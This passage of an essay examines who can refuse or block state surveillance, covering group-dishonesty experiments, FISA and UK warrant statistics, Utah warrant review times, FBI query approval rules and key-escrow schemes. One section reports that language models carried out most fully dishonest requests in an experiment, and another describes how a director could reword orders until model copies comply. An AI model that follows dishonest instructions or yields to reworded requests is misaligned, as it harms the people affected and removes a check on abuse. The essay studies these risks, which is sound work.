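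People can still stop a system, as they did in Amsterdam. Developers found that SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, and the city abandoned it after several audits. It was the only one of the six systems that officials had formally shut down. The auditors and city officials who stopped it had the authority to do so.

### Force still needs people

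People still carry out much of the last step in the chain. According to The Flaw, a Flock alert ends with an armed officer, and in one case the arresting officer reached a $35,000 settlement with the man he had detained, even though the judge reportedly blamed Flock.

Iran is a much larger example. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the headscarf rule. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the rule, and that the cameras did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died. It still depended on men who were willing to shoot, whom East Germany's leaders could not count on in Leipzig.

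This is consistent with the Chinese data, because facial recognition may discourage some smaller protests without stopping an uprising of millions. A government that can stop people from travelling by changing a code may also need soldiers less often. Machines that replace soldiers altogether, as in Forethought's scenario, are still a forecast.

### New hands at the suppliers

AI surveillance also depends on people the Stasi never needed, the staff of the companies that provide models and computing power. Some of these companies are outside the government's direct control and can cut off a service that thousands of civil servants would have kept running. Two recent disputes show how much this ability matters.

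The *Guardian* reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 kept its archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees were already protesting the company's work for the Israeli military, and the company dismissed several of them. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that an internal review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the unit's services but kept other contracts with Israel, including for cybersecurity.

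Smith also said that the *Guardian* had drawn on sources Microsoft didn't have, because the company does not look at its customers' content. A supplier that promises not to look can host a surveillance programme for years without knowing it, whereas Mark Klein could see where the cables went. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's refusal made the unit move its archive, but the unit apparently didn't lose it.

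The other dispute began before any known abuse. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US Defense Department under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. It said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance of Americans and that doing so would be illegal anyway. Amodei refused the demand in a statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do, since the government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

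The next day, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

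A company's refusal is far more visible than a clerk's, and Anthropic's started a national argument about a use that the department said it didn't want. But the department found another supplier within hours, much as an agency replaces a clerk. It could also punish the whole company, which gives the next supplier a reason to ask fewer questions. A cloud company may employ thousands of engineers, but a handful of executives decide whether to cut off a customer, so a government needs to persuade or frighten only them.

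The engineers can still leak or resign if they know what the customer is doing. They lose that chance when an agency runs freely downloadable models on its own computers, because no outside company has to keep the system running.

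## Experiments on joint approval and on delegating to machines

Clerks, key holders and cloud company engineers eventually have to decide whether to comply with a request. Historical records show what some people in that position did, but the cases differ in many ways at once. Experimenters can change a single detail, such as adding a second approver or moving the victim into the room, and count how many more people refuse.

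None of the experiments here involved surveillance. In the games about bribery and lying, the participants were mostly students playing for the price of a meal. They had no professional duty to refuse, no secret to keep and nobody to leak it to. A key holder with a reputation to protect might behave better, so the difference between two versions of a game is more informative than the percentages in either one.

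### Two officials and one bribe

Companies and public offices often require two people to approve a payment or a contract. This rule, known as the four-eyes principle, is a quorum of two out of two. It is a standard recommendation against corruption, but Schickora found no earlier evidence that it worked. He therefore tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011).

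In his game, a client has 12 units of money and can offer some of it to an official, who receives three times the amount offered. The official can turn the money down, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the client a favour. The favour gives the client 16 units and costs the official 4. It also costs outsiders 24, twice the combined net gain of the client and the official. The outsiders were either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribes. A purely selfish official would take the money and do nothing, so a corrupt deal requires the client to trust the official.

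With a single official, 25% of possible deals ended in a favour. Other officials worked in pairs, and the client got the favour only if both agreed. Each official answered alone, saw the partner's answer and, if they disagreed, answered again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. With pairs, the rate rose to 47% when each official received as much as a lone official would, and to 42% when the two had to split the bribe. If every offer were alike and each official decided independently, the rate should have fallen from 25% to about 6%.

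The officials' first answers help explain this. When the bribe was not split, both officials backed the deal at once in 24% of cases and disagreed in another 32%. If the game had stopped there, with either official able to block the deal, the pairs would have been about as corrupt as the lone officials. But in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements, the objecting official gave way and the pair granted the favour. With a split bribe, this happened in just over half of the disagreements.

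The officials made 132 statements to each other in chat. About 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders, and more than half were about how to get the most out of the client. When an official raised the harm, an argument for profit usually followed in the same conversation, and 82% of those cases ended in a favour.

Pairs were also better at bargaining. Schickora estimates that when each official received the full amount, a pair would repay an offer of 2 units with a favour 9% of the time, compared with 15% for a lone official. For an offer of 8 units, a pair would do so 72% of the time and a lone official 56%. When pairs had to split the bribe, clients raised their average offer from about 3.2 units to 4.2. A second official therefore raised the cost of bribery by about 30% rather than doubling it, which weakens the case that extra signatures will make a quorum hard to buy.

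The experiment included only 28 pairs of officials, and other tests give a less gloomy picture. Requiring two people to agree before paying a bribe made no difference when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, found that letting two bribe-takers communicate had no significant effect on them, so the chat may matter less than Schickora's transcripts suggest. These results don't establish that a second approver usually makes corruption worse, but they do show that one can't simply multiply the probabilities, as the independent model of five holders does.

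### Lying in pairs and threes

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) uses a game that resembles two people signing a form one after the other. The first person rolls a die in private and reports a number. The second sees the report, rolls another die in private and also reports a number. If the reports match, each person receives the reported number in euros. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

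Honest pairs would match one time in six, or 16.7%. Over 20 rounds, 20 pairs in Germany reported matches 81.5% of the time. Another 36 people played both parts alone and reported matches 55% of the time. Ten of the 20 second players reported a match in every round, which an honest player would practically never do. Five first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time.

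Lying fell when the second player received a fixed €1 a round, with matches dropping to 41.5%. That is still about two and a half times the honest rate, even though the second players' lies benefited only their partners. This version is the closest to a salaried key holder, who earns the same whether she consents or not. A fixed salary would remove one temptation, but she might still consent to please a colleague or the director.

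A second experiment, with 236 participants in Britain, gave similar results. Doubling the payoffs there made no significant difference to the amount of lying, so the small stakes may matter less than one would expect. But doubling them added only a few pounds, so the result may not hold for stakes as large as a million dollars.

People in groups can also talk each other into lying. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016), in *I Lie?*, showed 273 students in Munich a video of a die roll and asked them to report the number. Reporting a five earned the most, €10, and the experimenters knew what each student had seen. Some students reported alone. Others first chatted anonymously in groups of three, whose members had all watched the same video, and then entered their numbers separately. In half of these groups, each member was paid for her own report. In the others, nobody earned anything unless all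 three entered the same number.

Among the students who reported alone, 61.5% lied. After a chat, 86% lied in groups with separate pay and 90% in groups that had to agree. Kocher and colleagues also combined the answers of students who had decided alone into imaginary groups of three, and their counts allow a comparison of two voting rules.

| Share of the 39 groups in which | No chat (imaginary groups) | Chat, separate pay | Chat, all must agree to be paid |
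|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three lied | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| All three lied | 23% | 77% | 90% |

If a lie had needed the consent of all three people, at least one honest person would have blocked it in most groups that didn't talk. Groups that talked often had no honest person left to block it. A unanimity rule therefore protects much better than a two-of-three rule when people decide alone, but only slightly better once they have talked.

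Choosing honest members didn't prevent lying. All the students had also reported a die roll alone beforehand. In 24 groups, all three members had reported that roll honestly, but most of them still lied after the chat. Some had perhaps been honest only because they had already seen a five. Lying also became more common with practice, since students who never chatted lied more in the second round than in the first.

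Someone gave a reason for lying in 40 of the 78 groups, and a reason for being honest in only 19. Where someone argued for honesty, for instance by saying that the rules required it, members were generally less likely to lie. But groups inclined to be honest may simply have been more likely to produce such arguments. The chats also changed what students thought was normal. Afterwards they expected far more people in an earlier experiment to have reported a five.

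Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. On a scale from 0% (groups reported honestly) to 100% (they took as much as they could), the average was 35.6%, so Weisel and Shalvi's pairs lied more than most. The average was about 45% for groups that gave a single joint answer, 38% when members answered one after another, and 25% when they answered at the same time. The tasks differed too, so the format doesn't explain the whole gap.

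Lying also increased over repeated rounds, and people lied more when their partners did. But across all the experiments, having the same financial interest in lying made no clear difference to how much group members lied. This casts some doubt on fixed pay as a remedy. Leib and colleagues deliberately included only games in which nobody could be punished for lying. Key holders who could lose their jobs or go to prison would presumably be more careful, provided that somebody checks what they approve.

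Groups lied less when the cost fell on third parties instead of the experimenters' budget. In an article for Scientific American, Leib suggests making the harm more prominent and forgiving people who took part in wrongdoing but come forward. This is another reason to show a quorum's key holders how many people a request covers. The law could also protect a holder who signs something improper and later reports it.

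### Distance and the example of others

In most of these games, nobody met the victim. Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 are the best-known attempt to measure how people act when they do meet the victim. His participants, mostly local men aged between 20 and 50, believed they were helping with a memory study. An experimenter told each of them to give another man, the learner, a stronger electric shock after every mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks.

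Milgram changed the arrangement many times. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he reported how many people continued to the end in each version.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The learner is in another room | 26 of 40 |
| The learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant must press the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| Another person gives the shocks, and the participant has a secondary task | 37 of 40 |
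| Two people working alongside the participant refuse partway through | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

In the version with a secondary task, participants helped run the memory test while an actor pressed the switches. They could still have protested or walked out, but only three of the forty did. Many jobs in a surveillance agency are similarly indirect. A translator contributes to an arrest without making it, and a key holder's part is even smaller.

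Seeing others refuse had a much larger effect than distance. In one version, two actors posed as fellow participants helping to run the test. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and most of the real participants then stopped too. In another, with two experimenters, almost everyone stopped as soon as the experimenters began to disagree.

That result may be relevant to a quorum. Suppose three of the five holders approve the extension to the protest crowd and two object. If the agency's staff learned that two holders had considered the request improper, some of them might still refuse to work on it. A signature that doesn't reveal the split would keep that information from them.

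There are reasons to doubt these well-known figures. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants. Gina Perry, who listened to the original recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press people to continue. Many participants also suspected that the shocks were fake. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant to check whether these suspicions affected the results. In 18 of 23 versions, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. Milgram may therefore have overestimated how readily people obey when they believe they are causing pain.

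Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) repeated part of the experiment, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of 40 participants, 28 were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 at the same point in a similar version of Milgram's. Another 30 participants each saw an actor refuse early on, and 19 were still ready to continue, which was not significantly different from the 28 of 40. One refusal may be much less persuasive than two, or the original effect may have been exaggerated. Browning's evidence from Józefów also suggests that being close to a victim does not reliably stop people from harming them.

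### What this means for a holder and a clerk

A key holder approves surveillance from a distance, while another person or software does the watching. If Milgram's comparisons are even roughly right, she will be less likely to refuse than a police officer standing on the target's doorstep. Showing her a photograph and a few lines about each person might reduce that distance a little, but this would not work for a request that covers 4,000 people.

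A key holder's decision may also be influenced by the other holders. If two colleagues have already signed a request when she opens it, she may assume that they checked it properly. If the holders meet to discuss it, one who objects may end up apologising for the delay. The games with chat suggest collecting each holder's answer before she sees the others'. The holders could then discuss the request, after which they could withdraw consent but not add it. In Schickora's game with an undivided bribe, this rule would have kept corrupt deals to 24% or less. The rule would also slow down an honest holder who wanted to persuade the others that a kidnapping was urgent.

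Participants in most of the games earned money by going along, whereas an independent holder gains nothing when the director gets his way. The games are therefore better evidence about a quorum that the director is already trying to win over, with money or the promise of another job, than about five conscientious people who are merely busy. Milgram's secondary task is probably a better comparison for the busy holders.

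A clerk is closer to the target in one way, because she reads the actual messages and may learn about a divorce or a sick child. But she sees only part of the operation and relies on others to tell her its purpose. She may know that the messages are private without knowing whether there is a warrant. A key holder who receives an honest request knows the purpose but hardly anything about the people involved. An agency could tell clerks more about the operation and holders more about the people, but better-informed clerks would also be more likely to leak.

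Clerks also work in groups, and those in one office can persuade each other that everybody does this sort of thing. But there are far more clerks than key holders, and they work in different buildings under different supervisors, so that belief won't necessarily spread to other offices, while a single conversation can include all five key holders.

None of the participants could leak what they knew, as Edward Snowden did. An official in Schickora's game who thought the deal was wrong could only block it or give in. The games therefore test refusal, but in the historical cases leaks often achieved more than refusal did. This makes the games a fairer test of a quorum, whose main power is to refuse, than of a large staff.

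### Giving the order to a machine

When software replaces the clerk, it matters both what people ask the software to do and whether it carries out the request. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on these questions, with more than 8,000 participants. Nils Köbis also co-wrote the 2021 meta-analysis.

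Many of the experiments again used a die roll that paid more for higher reports. When people reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they had to write explicit rules for it, such as which number to report after rolling a two, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie, fewer than one in five chose full accuracy.

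The director of the protest agency could use the same vagueness. Ordering an analyst to call innocent people suspicious would be awkward, and the analyst might ask for the order in writing. Telling a system to "miss fewer threats" sounds responsible, but it may put thousands of innocent people on a list. A key holder could also deceive herself this way by having an AI assistant review requests and telling it to avoid unnecessary delays.

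In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to a human agent or to a language model (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3). The tasks were reporting die rolls and declaring income for tax. Participants didn't consistently request more cheating from the models than from people. But human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest requests, depending on the task, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

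This is the most direct experimental support for the worry that automation removes people who might refuse. But the human agents were strangers doing a short online task, and unlike a Stasi officer, they could refuse without losing a career. An agency's own staff may therefore refuse less often than the people in the experiment did, which would make the gap between people and machines smaller.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, since developers can make each version refuse more or less often than the last. Anthropic wants Claude to count itself among the many hands, which is an attempt to make it refuse more often, but an agency that trains its own model can make it refuse less.

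Köbis and colleagues also found that adding warnings against cheating to the models' instructions reduced dishonest behaviour but usually didn't eliminate it. General appeals to behave ethically did little. The most effective warning named the exact form of cheating and appeared alongside the user's own request. In a surveillance agency, the person best placed to add such a warning might be the director who wants the list extended.

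A model also might not recognise what to refuse. Misreporting a die roll is plainly lying, but neither a model nor a clerk can necessarily tell the purpose of an order to match faces with names. The clerk may have read about the protest that morning or know someone who was there, while the model may have only the information the agency supplies.

Replacing many clerks with copies of one model also changes the combined effect of refusals. If 60% of 3,000 clerks refused an order, 1,200 would still be working on it, and the other 1,800 would be difficult to ignore. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to respond alike, so the whole workforce may refuse at once, which would be hard to arrange among human staff. But the director can then reword the order in private, without causing any resignations, and try again until the copies comply.

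## How courts and oversight bodies approve surveillance requests

The participants in most of those experiments had little at stake beyond a few euros. Judges who approve surveillance have a professional duty to refuse improper requests, and some do this work for years. Governments publish counts of these judges' decisions, which are the closest thing to a large-scale record of a few people controlling whom an agency may watch. Most of these judges decide alone, so the record is better evidence about a single key holder than about five acting together.

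### Two counts of one court's decisions

In the United States, the government generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap someone inside the country for intelligence purposes. The court, usually called the FISA court after the 1978 act that created it, works in secret. Its judges mostly hear only from the government, although they can appoint an outside adviser. Critics have long accused it of approving requests without seriously examining them. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected only 21 applications in the roughly forty years before 2017, then denied 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017.

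A change in counting may explain some of that jump. A 2015 law requires the courts to publish their own figures, which appear each year in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The government publishes a separate count, and the two can differ widely.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported two counts of surveillance applications for 2025 to Congress. By the department's own count, the government filed 254 final applications. The court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, and changed the proposed orders in eight of them. By the courts' count, the government proposed 257 applications, of which the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The judges changed or refused about 3% of requests on the first count and 39% on the second.

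The difference arises because the government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the judges raise concerns, the government can rewrite the draft or withdraw it. The government's own count starts only after this exchange, so it leaves out any request the government dropped after learning that the court would deny it. A quorum's records could mislead in the same way if the director first asked the holders for their views by phone and formally submitted only the requests they favored.

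Even the courts' count doesn't show whether judges caught the requests they should have. Judges would approve 98% of requests if 2% were bad and they caught all of them, but also if 20% were bad and they caught one in ten. Refusals can be rare because judges are careless, or because applicants know what judges expect and prepare their requests carefully.

Judges also depend on the information in the application. In 2016 and 2017, four judges of the court each approved one of four successive applications for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, some of which concealed facts that weakened the case for surveillance. Reading the applications more slowly would hardly have helped the judges notice facts the FBI had left out.

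### Britain's double lock

Britain comes closer to a quorum. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, describes a "double lock" in which a secretary of state and then a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve a warrant for the most intrusive powers. This is a two-of-two threshold, so either person can block a warrant. However, if a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to decide again.

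The commissioners work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). The figures in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) show that they considered about 7,200 requests they could refuse, and refused 13. Some of these requests came from police and needed only a commissioner's approval. Eight of the refusals concerned warrants to hack particular phones or computers, and three concerned requests to retain confidential communications with lawyers. The commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases, most of which they approved after the applicant supplied it or revised the request. Britain doesn't publish anything like the FISA court's count of drafts, so it is unclear how many requests officials or ministers stopped before they reached the commissioners.

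The commissioners refused none of the 80 bulk warrants they considered. Bulk warrants let an agency intercept communications, hack equipment or acquire communications records on a large scale, and they can affect many people who are not suspected of anything. Eighty requests are few enough for each to deserve close attention, and the agencies presumably draft them with care. But each is counted as one warrant, just like a warrant to hack one phone, even though mistakenly approving a bulk warrant could affect far more people.

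The double lock also does not cover most British surveillance. About 95% of the authorisations in 2024 were for communications data, which are records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Officials, including specialist staff at IPCO, decide nearly all of these without a judicial commissioner. Applications for this data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024, while IPCO's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4% to £15.31 million. IPCO has reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work, and warns that further cuts might lead to fewer or less thorough inspections.

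The home secretary sets this budget and also signs warrants that the commissioners review, so one holder of the double lock controls the other's resources. Budget cuts can make the commissioners' review much less effective even if none of them is dismissed. There is no sign that the government cut the budget to weaken the double lock, and the chief commissioner attributes the cut to general pressure on public finances.

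The commissioners have one advantage over a key holder who only receives requests, because their office also inspects what happens afterwards. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024. But it depends on the bodies it inspects to cooperate. In 2023, the foreign secretary refused to give the chief commissioner certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

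### Three minutes per warrant in Utah

Neither country's figures include how long judges spend on each request. de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, could measure this because police in Utah apply for search warrants online. An officer fills in a template and sends it to the judge on call. The system records, to the second, when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides.

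The study covered 33,465 applications for ordinary police warrants, not intelligence surveillance, that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020. Some were for searches of homes, phones and online accounts. About a fifth of the approved applications were for drink-driving cases, where police often need a blood sample quickly.

Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, the time the earlier reading-time calculation allowed a key holder. One approval in ten took less than a minute. Drink-driving cases don't explain this speed, since excluding them raises the median for approvals only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. The online system may not explain it either, because the median was 2 minutes 12 seconds for the 84 warrant proceedings observed in a study published in 1985.

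De Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no correlation between an application's length and the time judges spent reading it. Once they controlled for other factors, each additional 600 words added about a minute, whereas an average adult reads about 238 words a minute. Judges can skip standard passages they have seen hundreds of times, but the researchers still conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the applications they approved.

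Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. This is surprising because a judge can stop reading once an essential element is missing, but has to check every element before approving. The researchers infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. The software may also widen the gap, since judges have to give a reason when they deny an application, but the warrant they send back when they approve one is already mostly filled in.

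Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on the first attempt and 98% eventually. About 70% of the applications that judges first denied or officers first withdrew were later approved. Officers submitted one application 17 times. Some officers therefore acted like the director who keeps rewording his request until three holders consent, though many officers may have been correcting mistakes.

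Some judges were also 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times as long. Judges were on call in shifts of a week to a month, so an officer who disliked the current judge could wait for the next one. The researchers found strong indications that some officers did this near the end of a shift. In a 3-of-5 quorum, the director has the same opportunity every day, because he can first ask the three holders who usually say yes.

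de Figueiredo and colleagues don't regard the process as pure rubber-stamping, since judges did turn some applications down. They had no independent measure of how many deserved refusal, and Utah's courts had not kept the text of the refused ones. They did read a random sample of approved applications closely, and found some that were unconstitutionally vague or relied on uncorroborated evidence.

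The state's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its methods. Some judges had reported that the system threw them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock and made the recorded time too short. The researchers found no signs of this, but they concede that their version of the data probably wouldn't have shown it. Apart from that possibility, the recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short, because the clock keeps running while a judge answers the phone. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell thinks other states probably have similar shortcomings.

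### How the FBI came to search less

The best evidence that an approval step can restrain an agency comes from the FBI. Section 702 of the FISA statute, the legal basis of the PRISM programme, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. When those foreigners write to Americans, the agencies collect the Americans' messages too. The FBI can then search its share of the collection for a particular American, a search officials call a US-person query.

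FBI agents once needed no one's permission for most of these searches. A FISA court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had searched the data for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests and, separately, for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An agent could search for thousands of people at once about as easily as for one.

The FBI began to change its procedures in 2021. Its software had included Section 702 data in searches by default, but now agents had to choose to include it. They also needed a lawyer's approval to search for 100 or more terms at once. In April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every US-person query in advance and banned most searches that sought only evidence of a crime.

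The figures for 2022 onwards appear in the government's summary *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

| Year | FBI queries about US persons | Main change in procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.96 million | Agents must choose to include Section 702 data, for part of the year |
| 2022 | 119,383 | The new default applies all year |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No major change |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval required for nearly every query from April |
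| 2025 | 7,413 | The approval rule applies all year |

The FBI first reported up to 3.4 million queries for 2021, but that total included repeated searches for the same term. The table gives the figure without duplicates. About 1.9 million of the searches in the original total came from a single investigation, in which the FBI looked for possible victims of Russian hackers, so the drop after 2021 partly reflects an unusual year. The change of default probably also reduced the number of searches, though it added no approval requirement.

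The 90% fall from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence for the approval rule, which applied for about eight months of 2024. The same act also introduced new penalties and reporting requirements, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the rule. Officials quoted in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* attributed the fall largely to a greater focus on technical and policy controls. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, also mentions caution among staff trying to apply the new rules correctly.

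If caution was important, most of the restraint happened before a supervisor could refuse a request. An agent who has to explain a search may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Supervisors could then approve every request, and the rule would still have prevented tens of thousands of searches because asking takes effort and makes agents feel personally responsible. Some of the abandoned searches may have been useful, but the totals alone can't show how many.

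The supervisors and lawyers also work for the FBI. Needing their approval can discourage a careless or nosy agent, but it offers much less protection if the FBI's leadership wants the search.

In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of earlier years had ended. But the review also described a tool that let FBI staff filter their results to messages involving a particular person. The department's lawyers learned about the tool in 2024 and were concerned that using it amounted to a query. The FBI had not been recording or approving those uses as queries, so the published query counts may be too low by an unknown amount. An approval rule or a cryptographic lock covers only the actions its designers thought to define as searches.

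Queries rose again in 2025, by 34%, though ODNI describes the increase as slight. Searches for material that officials may have to disclose in a court case, which one of the exceptions to the ban allows, rose from 113 to 1,081. ODNI says this number varies widely with the government's caseload.

### What three orders covered

Under Section 702, the FISA court reviews the categories of intelligence that the government wants to collect and the rules for handling it, but doesn't approve individual foreign targets. ExecutiveGov reports that the court issued three Section 702 orders in 2025, and ODNI estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets that year, up from 291,824 in 2024. The government filed 250 applications for the court's ordinary electronic surveillance orders, which covered between 500 and 999 people.

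One of the three orders added a purpose for surveillance. Congress had widened the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024 to include the international drug trade, and on 9 April 2025 the court approved a new category of collection on that basis. A quorum is supposed to control this kind of expansion in monitoring. The legislature and a court both had to agree to it, but the agencies could then choose their targets within the category without asking either.

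Section 702 also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2024 act renewed it for only two years, so it was due to lapse in April 2026. Supporters of a programme with an expiry date must win a new vote to keep it, and a quorum's consents could expire in the same way. But surveillance can continue after the law lapses, because the court's existing orders can run for up to a year after they are issued.

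### Dismissing the overseers

A government can capture an oversight body by selecting compliant members in advance or by dismissing those already serving. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a US agency that reviews counter-terrorism surveillance and advises the government on it. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

In January 2025, when one seat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was already vacant, the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving a single Republican. Without a quorum, the board couldn't formally open new inquiries or publish reports in its own name. In 2023, the three dismissed members had formed the majority that recommended requiring the FISA court's approval for US-person queries.

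Two of the dismissed board members sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that their dismissals were unlawful because the board could hardly oversee the executive branch if the president could remove its members at will. An appeals court then suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal. Such a lawsuit can take many months, and during that time the government has much of what it wanted, even if it eventually loses.

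The board had no power to block surveillance, so surveillance continued unchanged without it. By contrast, if adding names required three of five key holders, dismissing three of them would at first keep the monitor at its 200 names. An administration that wanted to expand it would have to find successors.

Cryptography could make it difficult for an administration to replace key holders it has dismissed. The two remaining holders couldn't issue shares to the successors by themselves, so unless the dealer had kept a copy of the key, the administration would need help from at least one of the dismissed holders. This protection depends on the holders keeping physical control of their shares. If the shares are on cards in an office safe, the administration can change the locks and give the cards to the successors.

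### What a key would and wouldn't change

A court order restrains an agency only as long as the agency obeys the law. If the NSA had needed the judges' key shares to read any copy of the data, it could not have bypassed the FISA court so easily after 2001. Requiring those shares would be an improvement on a warrant alone.

But a key holder can approve a request without reading it. A holder who approves in 57 seconds produces the same valid signature as one who spends an afternoon on the request. The Utah record suggests making approval at least as much work as refusal, for instance by requiring a written reason for both, and assigning holders at random so that the agency can't wait for a lenient one. The FISA court's two counts are a reason to record drafts and withdrawn requests as well as final decisions.

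The FBI figures suggest that approval is practical when someone wants to search for a particular person. Suppose five independent holders shared the work of approving the 7,413 queries of 2025, with three of them reading each request. They would receive about 30 requests per working day. If each reading took fifteen minutes, each holder would spend about four and a half hours a day on them, which is demanding but possible. At the 2022 level of 119,383 queries, each holder would need more than 70 hours a day. Approving all 349,823 foreign targets individually would take each holder about 210 hours a day.

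## What happened where systems relied on a few key holders

No government seems to have let key holders control its own surveillance for long. Most of the evidence therefore comes from failed proposals, companies that governments ordered to provide access, and groups that guard money, votes or internet addresses.

These are the main systems with a known threshold:

| System | Key holders | Needed to act | Needed to block |
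|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Two US government agencies | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Lavabit email, 2013 | The owner | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Ronin, 2022 | Computers run by a games company and its partners | 5 of 9 | 5 |
| Cryptographers' election, 2025 | Three election trustees | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Drift, 2026 | A security council | 2 of 5 | 4 |
| Internet root key, since 2010 | Volunteers from many countries | 3 of 7 at either of two sites | 5 at each site |

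### The Clipper chip's two agencies

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the US government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly planned an alternative, the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls strongly but left the authorities a way to listen. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it.

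Each chip had its own secret key. The government split this key into two shares and gave one to NIST and the other to an office in the Treasury Department. Every call carried a copy of its own key, locked with the chip's key. To listen in, the police would record the call, read the chip's serial number and send it to both agencies. If both agencies returned their shares, the police could combine them to unlock the call.

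Either agency could refuse, but both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, so all three answered to the president. Under the published procedures, the police only had to certify that they had legal authority for the wiretap, without showing the agencies the court order. An official who saw a serial number and a certificate had little reason to object. A single consent also gave the police a key that would open every recorded call from that device. The time-limited warrants that Lenstra and colleagues proposed in 1995 would have avoided this.

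The plan failed before anyone could learn how often the two agencies would refuse. Critics asked why criminals would buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The devices cost more than $1,000 each. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip, and the government had abandoned the scheme by 1998.

Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, also found a flaw. A chip was supposed to reject any call that lacked a genuine copy of the call's key, but its test for this was too weak. A user could get past the test by trial and error and keep the strong encryption without giving the police a usable copy of the key. NIST argued in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the method took too long for phone calls, and that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably use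 a different device. That was a fair answer to Blaze, but it also conceded the critics' point that criminals would avoid the chip.

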